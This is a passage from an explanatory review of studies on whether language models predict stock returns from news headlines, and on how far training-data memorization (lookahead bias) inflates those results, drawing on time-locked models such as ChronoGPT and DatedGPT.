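These answers contained some memory. Although the model had seen no news, a one-standard-deviation shift towards "up" was associated with a next-day return 0.127 percentage points higher. The relationship held only in the half of the sample with the higher Lookahead Propensity. The difference was also small, at about 3% of the normal variation in daily returns, so Kodak is an extreme case.

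Gao and colleagues then asked the model to judge the headlines and estimated an equation of this form:

return = a × S + b × L + c × (S × L) + company and date effects

S is the model's answer, scored 1 for good news, 0 for neutral and -1 for bad, and L is Lookahead Propensity. If memory affects the model's answers, they should predict returns better when it remembers the day more strongly, and c should be positive. If the model relies only on the headline, recall should make no difference and c should be zero.

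They estimated a at 0.141 and c at 0.162, with a t-statistic of 3.64, well above the usual threshold of about 2. An answer of "good" instead of "neutral" was therefore associated with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher when the model recalled nothing, and 0.30 points higher when it seemed certain of the outcome. A one-standard-deviation rise in Lookahead Propensity added 0.067 points to this difference in returns, or 32% of the average effect of 0.209. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that about a third of the model's pre-cutoff predictive power came from lookahead bias.

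That reading holds only if recall is unrelated to the importance of the news, which is doubtful. A model is more likely to remember days with big price moves, and good or bad news matters more on those days. S has only three values, so important and minor good news get the same score. The model's answers could therefore track returns more closely on the days it remembers, even if it never used its memory.

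The post-cutoff check doesn't settle this. Gao and colleagues repeated the test on 7,568 observations from 2024, after Llama-3.3-70B's cutoff, and found no significant value for c (a t-statistic of 1.06). But Lookahead Propensity was then close to zero for every observation, averaging about seven in a million, so the check had almost no variation to work with. In a parallel test on companies' investment spending, the "up" and "down" probabilities were significantly related to spending even after the cutoff. There was nothing to remember, so the query must sometimes pick up something other than memory. (That regression compared companies within broad industries, and the probabilities may simply reflect which companies usually invest more.)

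The first version also attributed much of the model's advantage in small stocks to familiar headlines, which seems inconsistent with GPT-4o's poor recall of small companies' prices. The revision omits this test, so it is unclear whether the result would hold with the better measure.

The 2024 data are a better test of the headline forecasts because they come from after the model's training cutoff, so recall can't explain the results. Each step up in the model's answer, from bad to neutral or neutral to good, went with a next-day return 0.436 percentage points higher, about twice the pre-cutoff figure. One year of data can't show that forecasts improve without lookahead bias, and 2024 may have been unusually predictable. *DatedGPT* (2026) similarly reports that models trained only on text from before a chosen date can predict returns from headlines.

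## Tests in which the model could not know the outcome

Lopez-Lira and Tang rely mainly on OpenAI's stated training cutoff for GPT-4, September 2021. In an online appendix, they consider whether GPT-4 might have seen later text anyway, perhaps during fine-tuning, the further training after the main training run.

### Could GPT-4 have seen later news?

As a check, they compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, whose training data they say ends in June 2021. For each headline, they multiplied each model's score (1, 0 or -1) by the stock's return after the news, then averaged the difference between the two models by year. They argue that if GPT-4 had memorized later news, its advantage should shrink over time as that information became stale.

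GPT-4's advantage in predicting drift was -0.4 basis points per headline in 2021, 8.9 in 2023 (t-statistic 3.35) and 3.7 in 2024. Its advantage in predicting the initial reaction was between 5.1 and 10.2 basis points throughout.

The 2021 figure is the most useful of these. Leaked text from just after the stated cutoff should have helped GPT-4 most in the last quarter of 2021, but GPT-4 had no advantage in drift then. The later rise is weaker evidence because OpenAI finalized this version of GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, so leaked text could have helped with headlines from 2022 and the first ten weeks of 2023. Such a leak would also have made GPT-4's advantage rise after 2021 and fall by 2024. Splitting the 2023 headlines at the mid-March date would be a better test, because a leak could not explain an advantage on later headlines.

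The comparison would also miss a leak that affected both models equally, since subtracting one model's performance from the other's cancels it out. The models also differ in ways unrelated to memory. GPT-3.5 rarely called news bad, so its short portfolio held about six stocks a day, compared with about 20 for GPT-4. GPT-4's advantage would therefore grow in any year when prices kept falling after bad news. Finally, the check doesn't directly test the returns behind the Sharpe ratio of 2.97, because drift in the appendix runs from the market's close to the next opening, while the main overnight strategy buys at the opening and sells at the close.

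OpenAI has published little that would settle the question. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that OpenAI fine-tuned the model using human feedback, but doesn't explain how the company built the training dataset. According to *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023), a survey of the field, the "overwhelming majority" of GPT-4's pretraining data ends in September 2021, so some of the data may be later.

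Tests of the model's knowledge support its stated cutoff. *Global-Liar* (2024) compares the accuracy of several GPT models, including the March 2023 version of GPT-4, on 300 statements from before September 2021 and 300 from after. Every version did markedly worse on the later statements. Stated cutoffs are not always reliable, though, and *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that the dependable knowledge of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, ends in September 2023, nearly a year before its declared cutoff. An error in that direction would not create lookahead bias here, because GPT-4 would know even less about the test period. However, a test of general knowledge could miss a few later articles about particular companies that leaked into the training data.

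Lopez-Lira and Tang concede that Llama 2's later cutoff may have inflated its results, but the largest Llama 2 model still had a Sharpe ratio for drift of only 0.97. Any such bias would have narrowed GPT-4's lead, so it can't explain why GPT-4 did better.

### Why the Sharpe ratio fell

The strategy's performance declined throughout the sample. How much of the decline could be chance depends partly on how precise each Sharpe ratio is. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√T, where T is the number of years observed, so a ratio measured over one quarter has a standard error of about 2.0.

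| Period | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

No two neighbouring periods differ by much more than chance would allow, but the overall trend is stronger evidence of a decline. A straight line fitted to the four figures, with more weight on the longer periods, falls by about 1.8 a year, with a standard error of about 0.8. If the true ratio had stayed constant, a trend at least that steep in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. The decline is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

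Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that growing use of language models made the market more efficient. In their theoretical model, the price after a news release is a weighted average of the judgments of quick and slow investors. When slow investors start using a good language model, their judgments improve, so the price immediately moves closer to the right level and there is less drift for others to profit from.

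This could explain some of the decline after 2022, but it doesn't fit the earlier fall well. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the ratio for 2022 was already far below that for late 2021. Lopez-Lira and Tang point out that GPT-3.5 came out in March 2022, and they cite evidence that hedge funds and other asset managers sharply increased their use of generative AI that year. Even so, those investors would have had to remove much of the drift within months. The later fall, from 3.68 in 2022 to 1.22 in 2024, fits the explanation better, but it is only about 1.3 standard errors. Lopez-Lira and Tang call their evidence suggestive and accept that changing market conditions may also have contributed.

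Market conditions matter because the strategy made most of its money by shorting smaller companies. After bad news, the smallest third of companies fell by a further 0.70% on average, while the largest third rose by 0.06%. If bad news about small companies happened to have longer-lasting effects in late 2021 and 2022, the strategy would have done unusually well then, regardless of who was using language models. This explanation remains possible even though the long-short portfolio had little exposure to movements in the market as a whole. Results for news released during trading hours also do little to settle the question. The strategy that traded on that news from one close to the next had significantly positive Sharpe ratios in 2022 and 2023 but not in early 2024, and Lopez-Lira and Tang consider this evidence of a decline less clear.

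Leaked training data could also produce a high Sharpe ratio just after the stated cutoff and lower ones later. Two findings count against this explanation. GPT-4 had no advantage over GPT-3.5 in 2021, and drift was concentrated in small companies, while leaked news would more likely concern large ones. Leaving out the first quarter would also lower the Sharpe ratio for the whole sample only from 2.97 to about 2.7.

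The strategy's Sharpe ratio averaged about 2.0 over 2023 and the first five months of 2024, with a standard error of about 0.8, and all but the first ten weeks came after OpenAI finalized the model. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4 could predict drift without having seen the outcomes. However, a trading cost of 10 basis points per round trip lowers the ratio by about 1.7, so the result is poor evidence that the strategy is profitable.

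### Models trained only on earlier text

The period after a model's training cutoff is often too short to distinguish skill from chance, as *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) warns. One solution is to use time-locked models, which are trained only on text published before a chosen date. A researcher can test a model with a 2007 cutoff on news from 2008, one with a 2008 cutoff on news from 2009, and so on. This produces many years of forecasts without lookahead bias.

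He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained two series of models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, each with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. They trained the first versions on text published before 2000, then made each later version by continuing the training on the next year's text.

They used the models to convert each company's daily headlines into embeddings, rather than asking whether the news was good or bad, and ran regressions on past returns to learn which patterns preceded price rises. Each forecast used only regressions from earlier months. From January 2008 to July 2023, their portfolio bought the 10% of stocks with the highest predicted returns and shorted the 10% with the lowest.

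In the March 2025 version of the study, portfolios based on ChronoBERT's predictions had a Sharpe ratio of 4.80, and those based on ChronoGPT's had a ratio of 4.48. The ratio was 4.90 with Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose training data covers the entire test period. Songrun He and colleagues conclude that lookahead bias is modest in this setting. They kept that conclusion in the July 2025 version, in which they enlarged ChronoGPT to about 1.5 billion parameters.

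The comparison doesn't isolate lookahead bias, because Llama 3.1 has 8 billion parameters, more than 50 times as many as ChronoBERT. If Llama's better grasp of language improves its forecasts, the small gap between the models implies that lookahead bias adds little. But Llama's embeddings may be less suited to this task, and lookahead bias could be offsetting this. He et al. note that the regression can compensate for a model's weaker language ability. The result may also not apply to direct questions, because a model can answer those from memory, while a regression must find a pattern in the embeddings that held in earlier months.

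To check for leaks, He and colleagues asked each version to fill in missing words about American presidents and major events. No version named a first-term president elected after its cutoff, and none supplied the missing word for a later event such as the COVID-19 pandemic. A few correctly named Donald Trump as the president taking office in 2025, but he had already served a term. These tests would catch widespread leakage but would miss a few misdated articles about small companies.

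### The same model with and without later data

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which introduces an instruction-following version of ChronoGPT, recommends comparing models of similar size, which removes part of the difficulty. *DatedGPT* goes further by comparing versions of the same model with different cutoffs.

DatedGPT is a series of twelve models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, with yearly training cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The researchers, three of whom also worked on Lookahead Propensity, trained each model from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They selected web pages by the date a program collected them, so no model was trained on pages collected after its cutoff.

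To teach the models to follow instructions, the researchers used a modern language model to turn web pages into questions and answers. The modern model could have added facts from later years, so they allowed it to use only content from the page and a fixed list of connecting words. A program rejected any answer that broke this rule.

They tested the models on 61,290 observations from 2014 to 2024, each containing a company's headlines from one day. They prompted the models to classify the news as good, bad or neutral for the company's stock price. In the test without later data, the previous year's version classified each headline, so the 2013 version classified news from 2014. In the test with later data, the 2024 version classified all the headlines. The researchers repeated the tests with ChronoGPT and with PIT, a time-locked series with 4 billion parameters. The table gives results for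 long-short portfolios before trading costs.

| Model | Daily return without later data | Daily return with later data | Sharpe ratio without later data | Sharpe ratio with later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 0.73% | 1.02% | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| DatedGPT, base | 0.09% | 0.24% | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| PIT, base | 0.57% | 0.90% | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT, instruction-tuned | 0.12% | 0.40% | 0.86 | 1.46 |
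| ChronoGPT, instruction-tuned | 0.13% | 0.32% | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| ChronoGPT, base | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The results from models trained without later data are the best evidence that a language model can predict returns from headlines over a long period without knowing the outcomes. They also suggest that performance depends on more than a model's size. Lopez-Lira and Tang argue that only sufficiently advanced models can make profitable predictions, and GPT-2 lost money on drift in their tests. But the instruction-tuned version of DatedGPT did well, even though DatedGPT is about as large as the biggest version of GPT-2.

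Differences between models affect these results far more than access to later data does. Instruction tuning raised DatedGPT's Sharpe ratio from 0.78 to 3.20, but PIT's fell from 3.37 to 0.86 after tuning. ChronoGPT did poorly when the researchers asked it questions, although He and colleagues obtained a ratio of 4.48 by feeding an earlier version's embeddings into regressions. In a comparison of two unrelated models, such differences could easily look like lookahead bias or hide it altogether. For example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an ordinary Meta model close to DatedGPT in size, had a higher Sharpe ratio than the time-locked DatedGPT (3.60 against 3.20). But a one-standard-deviation rise in its score was associated with a smaller increase in the next day's return (24.9 basis points against 28.3).

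### How large is the lookahead premium?

For the instruction-tuned DatedGPT, adding later data raised that increase in return from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points. If lookahead bias accounts for the whole difference, it produced about 14% of the predictive power of the version with later data. Gao and colleagues estimated about a third for Llama-3.3-70B, using a different method. A much larger model can probably memorize more, so the 14% figure may not apply to leading commercial models.

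*DatedGPT* emphasizes a larger figure, a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points with a t-statistic of 10.65. It comes from an equation of this form:

return = b₁ × F + b₂ × (L - F) + company and date effects

F is the score from the version without later data, and L is the score from the 2024 version. The premium is the increase in return associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in L - F. If b₂ is positive, the 2024 version's score helps predict returns even when F is known.

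That extra information need not come from the future. Suppose two analysts read the same headline, neither knows what will happen, and each sometimes misreads the news. Their combined judgment will usually be better than either one alone, so the second analyst's score will also have a positive b₂. The premium therefore probably overstates lookahead bias. A useful control would compare two versions with cutoffs before the news, such as the 2013 and 2015 versions judging headlines from 2016. Any premium between them would have to come from something other than knowledge of the outcome.

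Even the simpler comparison may include other effects. The 2024 version of DatedGPT averaged 41.8 on general language tests, against 39.4 for the 2013 version, so it may be better at interpreting headlines. The researchers consider this an unlikely explanation, because they trained every version on the same amount of text and PIT's time-locked versions performed steadily after 2014. But the versions also gave different patterns of answers. The regression results imply that PIT's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.89 without later data and 0.56 with it. A difference that large probably reflects how often the model gave each answer as well as what it had memorized.

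Investors also could not have earned the returns in these tests. Researchers trained DatedGPT's 2013 version only on old text, but they used methods that didn't exist in 2014. If investors had used such models then, their trading might have removed much of the drift, as Lopez-Lira and Tang believe happened later.

### Using a model's memory to make forecasts

Memorization is a problem when a test covers a period in the model's training data. *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule* (Lehner and Lopez-Lira, 2026) instead uses a model's memory as a record of what the public knew at its cutoff. Lehner and Lopez-Lira took twelve fixed versions of OpenAI models from 2021 to 2025 and used each version to score the outlook for about 7,000 American stocks. They adjusted the scores for differences between industries and compared them with what happened afterwards.

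Companies with better scores tended to have higher returns over the following month, and analysts tended to raise their forecasts and price targets for them. The relationship with returns had a t-statistic of 6.02 in a regression that combined all twelve versions and controlled for existing valuations and standard predictors of returns. It generally strengthened over longer periods but weakened at some intermediate ones.

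In the combined data, the scores predicted returns better for companies that many analysts follow. Lehner and Lopez-Lira conclude that investors' problem is the difficulty of combining information scattered across many documents, not a lack of attention. In the headline study, by contrast, the drift was strongest in small stocks, and the proposed cause was slow reactions to individual news stories. Both findings can be true, but the result from the combined data doesn't replicate the headline study's.

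The evidence is less extensive than the number of stocks suggests. Twelve model versions provide at most twelve starting dates, and because stocks move together, one unusual month could affect thousands of observations. The method also depends on accurate cutoffs, since even a few weeks of later text could reveal part of the return. Investors also could not always have used the scores in time. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until 18 months after its stated cutoff, so a forecast for the first month after the cutoff reflects information that was public then, but nobody could have used GPT-4 to trade on it that month.

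### Evidence from other models and markets

Post-cutoff results from Glasserman and Lin for GPT-3.5 and from Gao and colleagues for Llama-3.3-70B also suggest that headline scores can predict returns, but neither set shows that the strategy still works. Lopez-Lira told i3 Insights that the strategy might do better in less efficient markets. Gawronsky's result for Indian publishers is too imprecise to test this.

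Newer models have done less well at a harder task, forecasting events without current news. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tests six models on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, using only questions settled after each model's cutoff. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). The leading models barely beat a forecast based only on how often such events usually happen.

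This is consistent with the results from news headlines, because the models here had no headlines to interpret and could not search the internet. It is also consistent with Lehner and Lopez-Lira's results, because a slight tendency for better-scored stocks to do better can be detected across thousands of companies even when forecasts of individual events are poor.
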